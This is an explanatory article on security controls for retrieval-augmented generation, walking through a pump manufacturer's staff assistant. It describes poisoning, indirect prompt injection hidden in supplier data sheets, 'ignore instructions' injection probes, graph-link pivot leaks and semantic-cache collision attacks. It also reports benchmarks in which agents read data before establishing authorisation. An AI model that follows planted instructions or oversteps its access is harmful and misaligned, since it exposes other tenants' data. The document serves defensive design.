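# Security controls for retrieval-augmented generation: query isolation, retrieval limits, source validation, freshness checks and output checks

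## How a RAG system works and which threats the controls answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines a search engine with a language model to answer questions. For each question, the system searches a collection of documents, called the corpus, and gives the passages it finds to the model to use in its answer. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the method in 2020. A language model on its own can draw only on its training data, which doesn't include last week's price list or a company's internal rules. RAG supplies such material without retraining the model, and companies now use it for staff help desks, online shops and medical reference tools.

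Retrieval also creates security problems. The answer can expose a passage that the user has no right to see, and a false, malicious or outdated passage can change the answer. The controls guard against both problems, and following one question from start to finish helps show where they belong.

### One question, from intake to action

For example, a pump manufacturer might have an assistant for its staff. Human resources, finance, legal and engineering each keep documents in it that the others may not read, and all four share a set of company policies. Each department is a tenant, a group whose data must stay separate on shared infrastructure. Customers can question the assistant through the public website, where it should use only published manuals. Suppliers upload data sheets through a portal. An engineer asks, "How much can I claim for a hotel in Lyon?"

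The system prepares documents long before anyone asks a question, in a step called intake. Software copies the travel policy from a shared folder, extracts the plain text and records metadata: the owner, the permitted readers, the version and the provenance (where the document came from, who changed it and when). Later controls depend on this metadata. If intake drops the list of permitted readers, the search can't check whether the person asking is allowed to read the policy.

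Next, the system cuts the text into chunks, short passages that it stores and retrieves separately. This creates a security risk because a chunk can be separated from a warning elsewhere in the document. For example, an old policy may be marked "superseded on 1 March" on its first page but list hotel rates on page six. The chunk with the rates then lacks the warning, unless the system copies the metadata onto every chunk.

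An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that similar texts lie close together. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = E(q) · E(d) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(d)‖)

Here E(q) and E(d) are the embeddings of the question and the chunk, and a value near 1 means they point in almost the same direction. The system stores the embeddings and metadata in a database called the index. Attackers can reconstruct much of the original text from the embeddings, even though these look like noise to a human reader. *Securing RAG* (Ammann, Ott and colleagues, 2025), a review of RAG risks and countermeasures, therefore calls for protecting embeddings as strictly as the documents themselves.

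When the engineer asks a question, the system embeds it too, compares it with the index and selects the k most relevant chunks, called the top-k. If k is five, the system returns five chunks even if only one mentions hotels, unless the developers also require a minimum similarity. Many systems add reranking, in which a second model reads the question alongside each chunk and reorders the chunks or discards some.

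Prompt assembly then joins the developers' instructions, the question and the selected chunks into a single text for the model. In the notation of *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025), a retriever R takes the question q and the corpus D and returns a set of k documents, D_q, and a generator G produces the answer y = G(q, D_q). This step matters for security because nothing in the assembled text firmly separates the company's instructions from a sentence in a supplier's data sheet. It also matters because the model still draws on its training as well as on the passages, so an answer can contain statements that no passage supports.

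The engineer may then read the answer, say "up to €140 a night", or an expense program may use it to approve a claim. The system may also keep the answer in the conversation's memory or in a semantic cache, which reuses an earlier answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. An error that would be harmless on a screen can cause a wrong payment in the expense program, and a stored answer can reach someone who should not see it.

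*A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) places trust boundaries at two points, where outside documents enter the corpus and where retrieved passages enter the prompt. Hostile text stays in the corpus until somebody finds and removes it, and it can steer the model directly once it is retrieved into the prompt.

### Attackers and threats

The weakest attacker is a visitor to the manufacturer's help page, who can send questions and read the answers but cannot see the index. An engineer with a valid account can do more damage by copying out the engineering archive through several thousand questions, none of which breaks a rule on its own. A supplier can attack without asking anything, because the portal lets suppliers write into the corpus. Anyone with edit rights on the shared policies can do the same. A neighbouring tenant, such as an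 analyst in finance, sends questions that run on the same index, cache and hardware as questions from human resources.

Arzanipour and colleagues sort attackers differently, along two axes. The first is access to the system's internals. A black-box attacker sees only answers, while a white-box attacker can inspect embeddings or model parameters. The second is prior knowledge of the corpus or the training data. The combinations range from an "unaware observer", who has neither, to an "aware insider", who has both. Prior knowledge matters a good deal in practice, since a former employee who remembers contract titles can ask much more specific questions than a stranger. But neither axis covers whether the attacker can write to the corpus or shares a server with the victim, and these facts determine which control helps. Any of these attackers may also be adaptive, meaning they watch how a defence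 responds and change their next attempt to suit.

Seven threats follow from the pipeline, five of them attacks or failures of separation and two that need no attacker.

*Cross-tenant leakage* occurs when an answer to one tenant reveals data that belongs to another. For example, the engineer asks about hotel rates and the answer mentions finance's unpublished plan to cut travel. A missing permission check can cause this without anyone intending it.

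In an *extraction* attack, the attacker queries the system repeatedly to copy the corpus from its answers. Ammann and colleagues distinguish targeted attacks, where the attacker seeks a specific item, from opportunistic ones, where the attacker collects whatever the system reveals and sifts through it later.

*Membership inference* means working out from the answers whether a particular document is in the corpus. This can reveal confidential information even if the attacker never sees the document's text, such as the fact that a named employee has a disciplinary file.

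*Poisoning* means adding text to the corpus so that the system retrieves it and changes its answer. For example, a supplier might upload a pump data sheet that gives a false pressure rating and is worded to rank first for questions about that pump.

*Indirect prompt injection* also works through retrieved text, but the text contains instructions to the model instead of false facts. A supplier's data sheet could contain a hidden instruction to recommend that supplier. The risk is greater when the model can trigger actions in other software.

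*Stale content* is text that was once true but is now out of date. If last year's travel policy is still in the index, the assistant may quote the old figure of €110 from it, even though the document is genuine and its provenance record is accurate.

*Unsupported answers* contain claims that the retrieved passages do not support. Groundedness is the degree to which the passages support each claim in an answer. A well-grounded answer can still be wrong if the passage is false or outdated.

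### From a threat to a control

A control is easier to test if the threat has an exact definition, and Arzanipour and colleagues offer several. For leakage, let S be the sensitive part of the corpus D, and y the answer. Verbatim leakage occurs if

∃ s ∈ S such that s ⊆ y,

that is, if some piece of sensitive content appears word for word in the answer. Since a model can leak a document without copying it exactly, they also describe a looser measure of an attack's success: the similarity between the answer and a retrieved document reaches a threshold τ. The threshold is a real choice. Set high, it misses a paraphrase such as "finance plans to cut travel by a third"; set low, it flags ordinary overlap in wording.

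The definition has a larger gap for a company with several departments, because S is a fixed set and the formula doesn't account for who is asking. A finance analyst should be able to read the travel budget and an engineer should not, but the formula treats both cases alike. A usable test needs a separate forbidden set for each user.

Their definition of membership inference is a game. A referee flips a fair coin to decide whether to pick a document that is in the corpus or one that is not. The attacker submits a question, receives the answer and the chosen document, and guesses how the coin fell. The system protects membership if no computationally feasible attacker's chance of guessing right differs from one half by more than a negligible amount δ. The game allows only one question, but a real attacker can ask hundreds and combine small hints, so a defence that meets this definition may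 still reveal membership over repeated questions.

For poisoning, the corpus D grows to D′ = D ∪ D_poi, where D_poi is the set of planted documents. The attack on a chosen question q\* succeeds if the retriever returns at least one of them:

R(q\*; D′) ∩ D_poi ≠ ∅

This measures exposure rather than harm, because the model may ignore the planted passage or give more weight to the legitimate ones around it. A filter at intake is meant to prevent exposure by keeping the intersection empty, whereas a method that weighs sources against each other is meant to limit the harm when planted text gets through.

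Ammann and colleagues use a matrix to show which of thirteen mitigations (M0 to M12) address which of eleven risks (R0 to R10). Some mitigations change the data: anonymisation permanently removes personal details, pseudonymisation swaps them for placeholders and restores them in the finished answer, and synthetic data replaces real records with artificial ones. Others limit what reaches the model: access limitation, a distance threshold (the minimum similarity mentioned above), summarisation of the retrieved passages, and re-ranking. The rest are stricter system instructions, input validation, evaluation of results, self-hosting the models, adding noise, and generally minimising exposure. Apart from two general risks, unknown vulnerabilities (R0) and the inherent limits of RAG (R1), the matrix pairs the risks with mitigations as follows.

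| Risk in the matrix | Mitigations marked as relevant |
|---|---|
| R2: leakage of retrieval data | All except pseudonymisation and self-hosting |
| R3: reconstruction of text from embeddings | Anonymisation, pseudonymisation, synthetic data, self-hosting, noise |
| R4: membership inference | All except pseudonymisation, self-hosting and re-ranking |
| R5: disclosure while embedding documents | Anonymisation, pseudonymisation, synthetic data, self-hosting, minimised exposure |
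| R6: disclosure while prompting the model | All except access limitation, system instructions and evaluation |
| R7: disclosure of the user's prompt to a cloud provider | Anonymisation, pseudonymisation, input validation, self-hosting |
| R8–R10: knowledge corruption, indirect prompt injection, indirect jailbreak | Access limitation, system instructions, input validation, evaluation, distance threshold, summarisation, re-ranking |

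Ammann and colleagues suggest finding the rows that apply by asking who uses the system (one person, the staff or the public), where it runs, where the documents come from and who can change them. The pump manufacturer has a public help page, uses a cloud-hosted model and accepts supplier uploads, so practically the whole table applies.

The matrix is a good checklist but a poor guide to priorities, because a mark shows that a mitigation bears on a risk but not how much. Ammann and colleagues mark system instructions against leakage and strongly recommend investing in them, but Arzanipour and colleagues, drawing on earlier experiments, report that telling a model not to reproduce its sources is only marginally effective. Noise is marked in four rows, although Ammann and colleagues acknowledge that it may not improve protection much. They also do not report how much each measure reduces speed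 or accuracy. Three data-manipulation risks share the same seven mitigations, so the marks do not distinguish a false pressure rating from a hidden command. The eleven risks do not include stale documents or shared caches.

Nouyep and colleagues address part of this with a meta-model, a template for describing the security of any RAG system. It links seven kinds of item in a causal chain. A RAG system exposes surfaces that enable attacks. An attack exploits a weakness and creates a risk to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Some mitigations remove the weakness, while others only reduce the risk.

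In the example of the supplier's false data sheet, the attack surface is document intake and the attack is corpus poisoning. The weakness is insufficient verification of data authenticity, listed as CWE-345 in a public catalogue of software flaws, and the risk is to integrity. Requiring a verified signature from the supplier removes the weakness. An alert when one document suddenly dominates the answers leaves the weakness in place but reduces how long the damage lasts. Of the 72 mitigations that Nouyep and colleagues collected, 43 prevent attacks, 20 detect them and 9 react to them.

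They filled the template from 43 publications and arrived at 38 attacks and 41 risks. A filter then adjusts the list to a deployment according to six properties: the type of RAG, the source of documents, network exposure, conversation memory, the location of the model and the ability to take actions. The pump manufacturer's system handles only text, so the filter removes five risks that concern knowledge graphs or images and leaves 36. Hosting the model in the cloud makes three of those worse. Closing the supplier portal and admitting only internal documents would reduce four poisoning risks without eliminating them. Ammann and colleagues go further and call knowledge corruption "not relevant" where only trusted administrators can change the data. Treating the risk as reduced rather than irrelevant seems right, since an administrator can be dishonest, lose a password, or index a supplier's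 email in good faith.

Poisoning accounts for 16 of the 38 attacks and extraction-type attacks for 11. These figures count published attacks, so they don't measure how often attackers use each type. One person extracted the data, nobody has yet validated the model on a production system, and the model treats attacks separately although an attacker may chain them. Of the 43 publications, 31 present attacks and 9 present defences. Many of the 72 mitigations come from the closing discussion of an attack paper, and attacks have already defeated some of them. Adaptive attacks got past detectors that look for statistically unusual text, and reworded questions got past similarity filters. Nouyep and colleagues found no documented mitigation for three of the twelve risks to the answer, including conflict between retrieved passages.

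Put together, the threats, controls and stages line up roughly as follows.

| Threat | Main controls | Pipeline stage | Closest risk in Ammann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-tenant leakage | Permission check on every chunk; separate caches and memory | Index, search, stored answers | R2 |
| Extraction | Limits on passages per answer and questions per user; monitoring | Search, prompt assembly, answer | R2 |
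| Membership inference | Noise in the selection of passages, with a limit on total disclosure | Search, answer | R4 |
| Poisoning | Verification of sources; comparison of several sources | Intake, search, prompt assembly | R8 |
| Indirect prompt injection | Removal of hidden text; separation of data from instructions; limits on actions | Intake, prompt assembly, downstream use | R9 |
| Stale content | Version and expiry dates; prompt re-indexing and deletion | Intake, index, search | None |
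| Unsupported answers | Check of each claim against the passages | Answer, downstream use | R1, in part |

### What the guidance asks for

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, provides the best-known community guidance. Its entry closest to RAG, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, covers unauthorised access, leaks between contexts, reconstruction of text from embeddings, poisoning, and unwanted changes in the model's behaviour. OWASP asks developers to use a permission-aware index with strict partitions between user groups, accept data only from verified sources, review and label data sets before combining them, and keep retrieval logs that nobody can alter. For documents with hidden instructions, such as a CV with white text on a white background, it recommends extraction tools that ignore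 formatting and detect concealed content.

OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its LLM Top 10 on 3 August 2026. Vector and embedding weaknesses fell from eighth to ninth of ten, with their scope unchanged, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by the security vendor Invicti. Most of the threats above fall under other, higher-ranked headings: prompt injection (first), disclosure of sensitive information (second), data and model poisoning (fifth) and misinformation (seventh). The ninth place therefore understates the risk to RAG systems.

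The ranking also mixes opinion with evidence. A vote of practitioners counts for three quarters of it, and 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 were detailed enough to classify, count for the rest. Invicti reports that the largest gap between the two was for misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top by incidents. That is a reason to take unsupported answers more seriously than security teams tend to. Prompt injection, by contrast, would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone, which OWASP attributes to the effort teams already spend on blocking it.

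ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, published its guide to securing RAG systems, *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*, on 17 November 2026. The guide covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of these systems and the risks of external sources, including how a system accesses, selects and uses them. ANSSI warns that attackers already use some of the published attacks on RAG components.

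"Query isolation" has no agreed standard definition. OWASP doesn't use the term, but it warns of a similar problem, "context leakage between users or queries". Here, query isolation means that one query can neither read nor influence the data, state or answers belonging to another user's query. A simple test is to change the personnel files, or have finance ask a hundred questions first, while keeping the engineer's question and every document the engineer may read the same. The engineer's answer should not change, apart from the model's ordinary random variation. A change to the shared travel policy, however, should alter everyone's answers. If that change is malicious, the problem is poisoning rather than a failure of isolation.

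Besides logging users in, the system has to apply each user's permissions to every chunk it searches and to everything it stores or reuses afterwards. In systems with several tenants, attackers may be able to infer facts about other customers' documents even with authentication in place, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced with OWASP.

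## Checking permissions before the search

The similarity formula ranks chunks by comparing them only with the question, so the ranking is the same whoever asks. If a finance analyst and an engineer both ask about hotel costs in Lyon, finance's confidential travel budget may rank first for both. Keyword search and reranking have the same weakness. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) describe this weakness as a gap between relevance and authorisation.

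On a file server this gap does little harm, because a person chooses a file and the server checks their permission when they open it. In a RAG system the software chooses the passages, so no permission check happens unless the developers add one. The language model is a poor substitute for that check. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026), a blog post on RAG design, argues that authorisation should stay deterministic and outside the model. The same person asking for the same document then always gets the same decision.

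### The condition for secure retrieval

For a question q from a user u, Arceo and Narsing define the documents that a secure search may return:

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

D is the corpus, θ is the minimum relevance, and P is the access policy, which gives "permit" or "deny" for each pair of user and document. A document must meet the minimum relevance and be permitted for that user. The policy does not depend on the question q, so rewording the question cannot turn a denial into a permit.

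With a fixed threshold, the order of the two tests makes no difference. But most systems return the top-k, and then the order matters. Let A(u) be the set of chunks that user u may read:

- Pre-filtering returns top-k(D ∩ A(u)), the k best chunks among those the user may read.
- Post-filtering returns top-k(D) ∩ A(u), the k best chunks in the whole corpus minus the forbidden ones. The user may get fewer than k chunks, or none.

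If the check works, both methods keep forbidden chunks out of the prompt. But post-filtering fails the isolation test from the previous section. Suppose human resources adds thirty files about disputed hotel bills. These can push the travel policy out of the top-k, which changes the engineer's answer even though the engineer can't read any of the new files. An empty result may also lead the engineer to suspect that another department has documents on the subject.

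Namboothiri calls the stricter rule "authorization-first retrieval": permissions determine which chunks the search may consider in the first place.

### Where to put the check

The simplest design gives each tenant a separate index. The server looks up the engineer's department at login and sends the question to engineering's index, which contains no finance documents. Infrastructure costs then grow with the number of tenants, even if some of them hardly use the system. The pump manufacturer would also have to keep an up-to-date copy of the shared travel policy in all four indexes, or search a fifth index and merge the results. Because the indexes are divided by department, they can't hide a disciplinary file that only two people in human resources may read from the rest of that department. A routing mistake also exposes a whole department's documents.

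Splitting data too finely also hurts the search. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), a study of what agents store between conversations, compared a shared store that checks permissions with a separate store for each session. The shared store's recall was 0.233 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning that it returned a larger share of the items the user needed and was entitled to see.

A cheaper way to separate data is to divide a shared index into named partitions, called namespaces. The application adds a name, such as "engineering", to the query, and the database searches only that partition. One installation can then serve everybody, but the separation depends on the application supplying the right name every time. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) opens with the case of a RAG system that had good embeddings and a strong model but returned documents from another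 tenant's namespace.

A metadata filter allows finer permissions. The application sends the database the question's embedding and a condition on each chunk's list of permitted readers, such as "readers include engineering". The database then ranks only the chunks that meet the condition, a technique called predicate pushdown. The travel policy needs only one copy, labelled for all four departments. When Arceo and Narsing tested filtering by tenant on their own graphics hardware, it added 5.5 milliseconds, or 1.9%, to a search. The main danger is that a developer will write a new query and forget the condition.

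Row-level security addresses that danger by moving the rule into the database. An administrator attaches the rule to a table once, and the database applies it to every query, including those written without permissions in mind. But in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, superusers bypass these rules, and so does the table's owner by default, so an application that connects through such an account can read every row in the table. The application must also pass the correct user identity to the database.

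Budigi and Sirigiri compared filtering in the database with filtering in application code, using 50,000 documents and 20 tenants. In one version, the application searched the embeddings, looked up the metadata in a separate table and merged the results. In the other, a single PostgreSQL query did all three steps. The application version leaked on two of 1,000 queries and the database version on none. For queries restricted by tenant and category, the median time was 1.77 milliseconds in the application version and 0.46 in the database version. They estimated that keeping the systems consistent takes about 1,800 lines of code in the conventional design and 120 with a single database.

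Budigi and Sirigiri simulated the filter bugs that caused the two leaks, so 0.2% is not an estimate of how often real applications leak. They credit the zero leaks to row-level filtering by the database engine, but the query they print contains the tenant condition in an ordinary WHERE clause. A true row-level policy would still apply if a developer left that condition out. The result is therefore better evidence for keeping permissions and embeddings in one place than for row-level security itself.

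A condition inside the query does not always run before the ranking. Budigi and Sirigiri used version 0.6.0 of pgvector, PostgreSQL's extension for vector search. When that version uses its fast approximate index, it first collects the nearest chunks, 40 by default, and then applies the condition. This is post-filtering, even though the database does it. Developers therefore need to measure what their database returns under realistic permissions.

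In the usual form of post-filtering, the application searches the whole corpus, checks the user's permission for each returned chunk, and discards those the user may not read. This works with any database and suits companies that keep permissions in a separate system. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, a guide to an open-source permission service, describes document-level checks that developers can add whichever vector database they use. The disadvantage is that forbidden text leaves the database before the check, so it can end up in a log, pass through an external reranking service, or reach the model if the filter has a bug.

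In *Protection Is Not One Event*, a survey of 118 studies of RAG defences, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an experiment by Namboothiri in which retrieving first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of base queries. A working filter placed before prompt assembly should stop that text from reaching the model, so the figure probably reflects what the search returns before the check. This design therefore depends heavily on the filter working every time.

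### What a permission check prevents

In May 2026, Arceo and Narsing published the most detailed test of these checks. They invented three tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each and some deliberate overlap in topics. They sent each version of the system 300 questions that users were entitled to ask and 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user asking for engineering documents. They also sent 90 injection probes, in which the user told the system to ignore its instructions, impersonated another role, disguised the request as debugging or manipulated the context.

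The check used attribute-based access control, which compares attributes of the user, such as team and project, with those that a document requires. It ran before the search, to decide whether the user could search a given store, and again afterwards on each chunk. Arceo and Narsing also varied where the control loop ran. This loop passes the model's requests to the search and other tools and returns the results. It can run on the client (the user's own application) or on the company's server.

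| Version | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked | Median time per authorised question | Questions per second, 25 at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client, no check | 98–100% | 72 of 90 | 3.6 s | 5.4 |
| Client, with check | 0% | 0 of 90 | 3.4 s | 4.2 |
| Server, no check | 98–100% | 56 of 90 | 7.5 s | 2.2 |
| Server, with check | 0% | 0 of 90 | 6.4 s | 2.6 |

The leakage without a check is so high partly because of the questions. A question about engineering documents matches those documents best, so an unprotected search returns them. The figure does not mean that nearly every ordinary question in a company would leak. In a separate test with artificial embeddings, where documents from different tenants had a similarity of about 0.95, 52% of queries leaked.

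The injection probes failed against the check because the policy doesn't depend on the question's wording. A user can claim to be the head of finance, but the server takes their identity from the login. This protects against instructions in a user's question, but it doesn't stop the model from following hostile instructions in a document the user is allowed to read.

Zero leaks in 300 probes would, on its own, still be compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 1%. The check's fixed rule is a better reason for confidence. It holds as long as the login system matches each user to the right tenant, ownership labels are set at intake and cannot be changed later, and the database applies its filters correctly. Arceo and Narsing also assume that the model may reveal anything it receives, so the check has to come before prompt assembly. Their guarantee excludes compromised servers, dishonest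 operators, leaks through timing or caches, and anything the model learned in training.

The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search. About 14 of these were a round trip to the login server, finding the right document store took about 5, and the policy decision took less than 1. Generating the answer took 3 to 7 seconds through a commercial service, so users would not notice the difference. The versions with the check were slightly faster in the table because response times at the external model provider varied by far more than 19 milliseconds. With 25 simultaneous questions, throughput with the check fell by about a fifth on the client and rose on the server. Arceo and Narsing conclude that the check does not reduce throughput, but one test of each version can't distinguish a small real slowdown from variation in the provider's response times.

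### Why the client cannot enforce the check

The version with the check in the client leaked nothing, but only because the test client ran the check. Users control the software on their own machines, so they can modify the application or write a short program that calls the unprotected search directly. Arceo and Narsing point out that leakage then returns to the level without any check. The company's server has to check permissions, using an identity it has verified itself.

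However, running the whole control loop on the server added about 3 seconds per question and roughly halved throughput at high load. To protect retrieval alone, a company could leave the loop on the client, as long as the server offers no unprotected search. Running the loop on the server also controls which other tools the model can use and what a conversation carries from one turn to the next. Arceo and Narsing expect many companies to combine the two, with permissions, stored state and audit logs on the server and the rest of the agent's logic on the client.

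### Where the missing chunks go

Post-filtering, which checks permissions after the search, can block restricted chunks and still miss permitted ones that answer the question. Arceo and Narsing measured this with Recall@5, the share of the relevant chunks that appear in the five results. They used sqlite-vec, a small vector database that cannot filter during the search.

| Chunks in the corpus | Recall@5 with post-filtering |
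|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

No forbidden chunk got through at any size, but with 50,000 chunks the search almost never returned what the user needed. Arceo and Narsing state that databases filtering inside the search keep recall at 1.000 throughout.

The engineer's hotel question shows what can happen. Suppose the assistant needs five chunks and, to be safe, fetches 25 before checking permissions. Finance has plenty of text about hotels in Lyon, and so does human resources. The ranking might look like this:

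| Rank | Chunk | May the engineer read it? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–18 | Finance: hotel invoices and travel budget | No | Fetched, then deleted |
| 19–25 | Human resources: disputed hotel claims | No | Fetched, then deleted |
| 26–30 | Finance: supplier contracts with hotels | No | Never fetched |
| 31 | Shared travel policy: up to €140 a night | Yes | Never fetched |

The travel policy is still in the index, but the search stops six places too early and the engineer gets nothing. The model's answer may then be that no rule was found, or a figure guessed from its training. Pre-filtering would remove the first thirty chunks before ranking, so the policy would come first.

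Fetching more candidates helps only up to a point. Suppose the engineer is allowed to read 100 of 50,000 chunks and those 100 are scattered evenly through the ranking. The search would have to fetch about 2,500 candidates on average to find five readable ones. A system can keep fetching until it has enough, but searches will then be slowest for the users with the fewest permissions.

The published recall figures probably exaggerate the loss in real use. Each equals 100 divided by the number of chunks, which is the recall expected from fetching 100 candidates if the wanted chunks were ranked at random. A real embedding model would rank them nearer the top. The figures also do not quite match the method Arceo and Narsing report, which fetches five times as many candidates as needed, or only 25 for five results. The problem is real, but its size depends on how much of the corpus a user may read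 and how closely the forbidden documents match the question.

In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, post-filtering had the same recall as pre-filtering. Without permission checks, forbidden items entered 82% of 100,000 contexts, and both methods reduced this to zero. The post-filter fetched 20 items at a time and each test contained only eight distracting items, so the wanted ones always fitted. A small team with mostly shared documents may see the same result, but a small department in a large company is closer to the case in the table above.

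Precision, the share of returned chunks that are relevant, can make post-filtering look better than it is. In the test with artificial embeddings, Arceo and Narsing found that filtering after the search raised precision from 0.200 to 0.433, while precision with a separate index for each tenant stayed at 0.200. All three versions found every relevant chunk. Precision probably rose because the filter returned shorter lists. If one of five returned chunks is relevant, precision is 0.2, and removing two or three of the others raises it without finding any more relevant chunks.

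Pre-filtering and post-filtering also work well together. Arceo and Narsing's software filters during the search where the database allows it, then checks every chunk again. Pre-filtering preserves recall, and the second check catches errors in the database's filtering.

### Checking every further retrieval step

In a hybrid RAG system, a vector search finds a few chunks, and the software then follows links in a knowledge graph, which connects documents through the people, companies and products they mention. This helps answer questions that need facts from several documents. But if the system checks permissions only during the vector search, the links can lead to documents the user isn't allowed to see.

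*Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) tested this with 1,000 synthetic documents from four tenants. The vector search filtered by tenant and leaked nothing in 500 queries. Adding graph links without a further check caused leaks in 334 of 350 ordinary questions, or 95%, with no attacker involved. On average, 16 of about 110 items in the context were forbidden.

All these leaks followed the same two-step route. An engineering document that the user could read mentioned a shared supplier, and the supplier's entry in the graph linked to another tenant's confidential file. Employees, compliance standards and dates created similar links. The leak rate was 70% in 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron, and 9% in annual reports from 20 companies, where the documents shared fewer distinctive names.

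Checking permissions at every link removed all the measured leaks and added no noticeable delay. It also reduced the average context for ordinary questions from 110 items to 56. Only 16 of the 110 had been forbidden, so the check removed some permitted material too. Any later step that fetches text, such as opening a linked attachment or loading the pages around a chunk, needs the same check.

### Wrong and missing labels

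All these designs depend on correct permission labels. If someone saves the salary plan in a folder open to all staff, the policy permits the engineer to read it and every check will let it through. If the company withdraws a permission but the index still lists it, the checks will also let the document through until the next index update.

Thornton reports that checking every link prevented all measured leaks with up to 5% of the labels wrong. Liu and colleagues, summarising the same work, say hybrid systems are still vulnerable when 5% to 10% of labels are randomly corrupted. The two accounts agree if leaks begin at around 5% in this test, but a 5% error rate is not safe for a company. In a corpus of 100,000 chunks, wrongly labelling even 1% as open exposes 1,000 chunks, any of which can appear when somebody asks a matching question. A test with a few hundred questions can easily miss them.

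Thornton also tested attackers who forged the tenant label on documents they had uploaded, and found no leaks. This result offers limited reassurance, because a false label on the attacker's own file doesn't give access to anyone else's files. It can, however, place the attacker's text in another tenant's search results, which makes poisoning possible. The system should therefore assign labels at intake and never accept them from the uploader.

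The system must also either allow access to documents with missing labels (failing open) or deny it (failing closed). Liu and colleagues removed 12.5% of the labels in a test with 192 documents and a fail-open policy, and the model again copied protected passages word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. Failing closed would hide those documents from people who need them until somebody adds the labels. It is still usually the better choice for confidential material, because users report missing documents but rarely report ones they should not have seen.

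### Inferring permissions from text

Labelling thousands of old documents is expensive, so some developers use a language model to work out the permissions instead. Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *ARBITER*. The model uses a description of the user's role to judge whether someone in that role should be asking the question, then checks the generated answer against the role as well.

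They tested the learned filter on 603 spell descriptions from the game Dungeons & Dragons, where each class of character may use only certain spells. The correct result was to block 261 of the 389 questions and allow the other 128. They compared it with a static filter that matched the user's class against the labels on each spell. The learned filter scored between 0.83 and 0.89 on F1, a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms, and the static filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

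The published precision and recall imply that the best learned version let through about 23 of the 261 forbidden questions and blocked about 35 of the 128 legitimate ones. With the same model, the static filter let through about 5 forbidden questions and blocked about 32 legitimate ones. An access control that misses one forbidden question in eleven is too weak to use alone, because a user who gets a refusal can rephrase the question.

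The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the static filter. Lorenzo and colleagues trace its errors to a similarity threshold that discarded relevant documents and to the model answering from its own knowledge of a well-known game. Neither is a mistake in the permission check, and the second is less of a concern for something like a company's salary plan, which a model is unlikely to know from training. Another learned filter, described in the survey by Liu and colleagues, caught only 74% of confidential queries when users left out the project's name. Learned filters may still be useful for suggesting labels for a person to confirm, or as an extra check after a fixed rule.

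### Agents with broad credentials

The secure-retrieval condition also fails if the system checks the wrong user's permissions. Many assistants connect to company systems through their own account, which can read almost everything. When the engineer asks a question, the database checks the assistant's permissions instead of the engineer's, so it returns finance's files. Security researchers call such an assistant a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its broad rights on behalf of someone who lacks them.

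*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that developers often give agents every tool and credential from the start because agents are useful for handling many kinds of tasks. According to *AGENTCAP* (2026), these credentials often stay valid for a whole session. A hostile instruction in a retrieved document can then redirect an agent that already has permission, without having to defeat a permission check.

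Models do not reliably notice when a request is unauthorised. In *SudoBench* (2026), a test of how agents handle authorised and unauthorised requests, models refused only 40% of unauthorised requests when they had no information about permissions. With that information they refused 86%, but they completed only 61% to 63% of the authorised ones. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) found that agents sometimes read data before establishing that they were authorised to. On 12 of its tasks, pass rates ranged from about 31% for Doubao-Seed to about 86% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Better models help, but even the best of these results would be poor for a permission check.

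The remedy is to send the engineer's verified identity with every search and to limit what the agent can do at each step. *Authorization Architectures* recommends separate limits on the tools an agent can see, when it may use them, which records or recipients it may name, how much data it can retrieve, and what it may pass on to another agent. *AGENTCAP* replaces the session-long credential with unforgeable permissions for specific actions, and a gate outside the model checks each request. It also tracks where a request's details came from, so it can block a payment if the account number came from a suspicious document. In controlled tests, *AGENTCAP* blocked every unauthorised action and allowed every legitimate one.

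Even a perfect permission check does not stop authorised users from copying everything they are allowed to read, so the system also needs to limit how much they can retrieve. Researchers have rarely studied this risk. Only 16 of the 118 studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed consider an attacker with valid access.

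## Keeping users' queries apart in caches, memory and timing

Filtering every search correctly doesn't fully separate users, because an assistant also keeps data between questions. It may store finished answers, the model's intermediate calculations, past conversations, results from other software, and logs. If users share any of this data, one person's question can affect the response another person gets. The engineer might receive an answer that the assistant wrote for finance, or work out from an unusually quick reply that a colleague has just asked about the same contract.

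### Shared answers in a semantic cache

To reuse answers, a semantic cache turns each new question into an embedding, called its key, and compares it with the keys of earlier questions. Two questions with keys k₁ and k₂ match if

sim(k₁, k₂) ≥ τ

where τ is a similarity threshold that the developers choose. On a match, the cache returns the stored answer and the system skips the search and the model. It then also skips the permission check, which is part of the search. Suppose a finance analyst asks about hotel costs in Lyon and gets an answer that mentions the confidential travel budget. An engineer who asks a similar question an hour later may get the same answer, although nobody attacked the system and the search filter works perfectly.

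A shared cache also lets an attacker change other people's answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied collisions, in which two questions with different meanings get matching cache keys, in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*. The attacker asks a question that produces a harmful answer, and the cache stores that answer and returns it to a victim whose innocent question has a matching key. The attacker only has to ask questions, so if the manufacturer's public help page shared a cache with the staff assistant, a website visitor could do the kind of damage that otherwise requires a supplier's upload rights.

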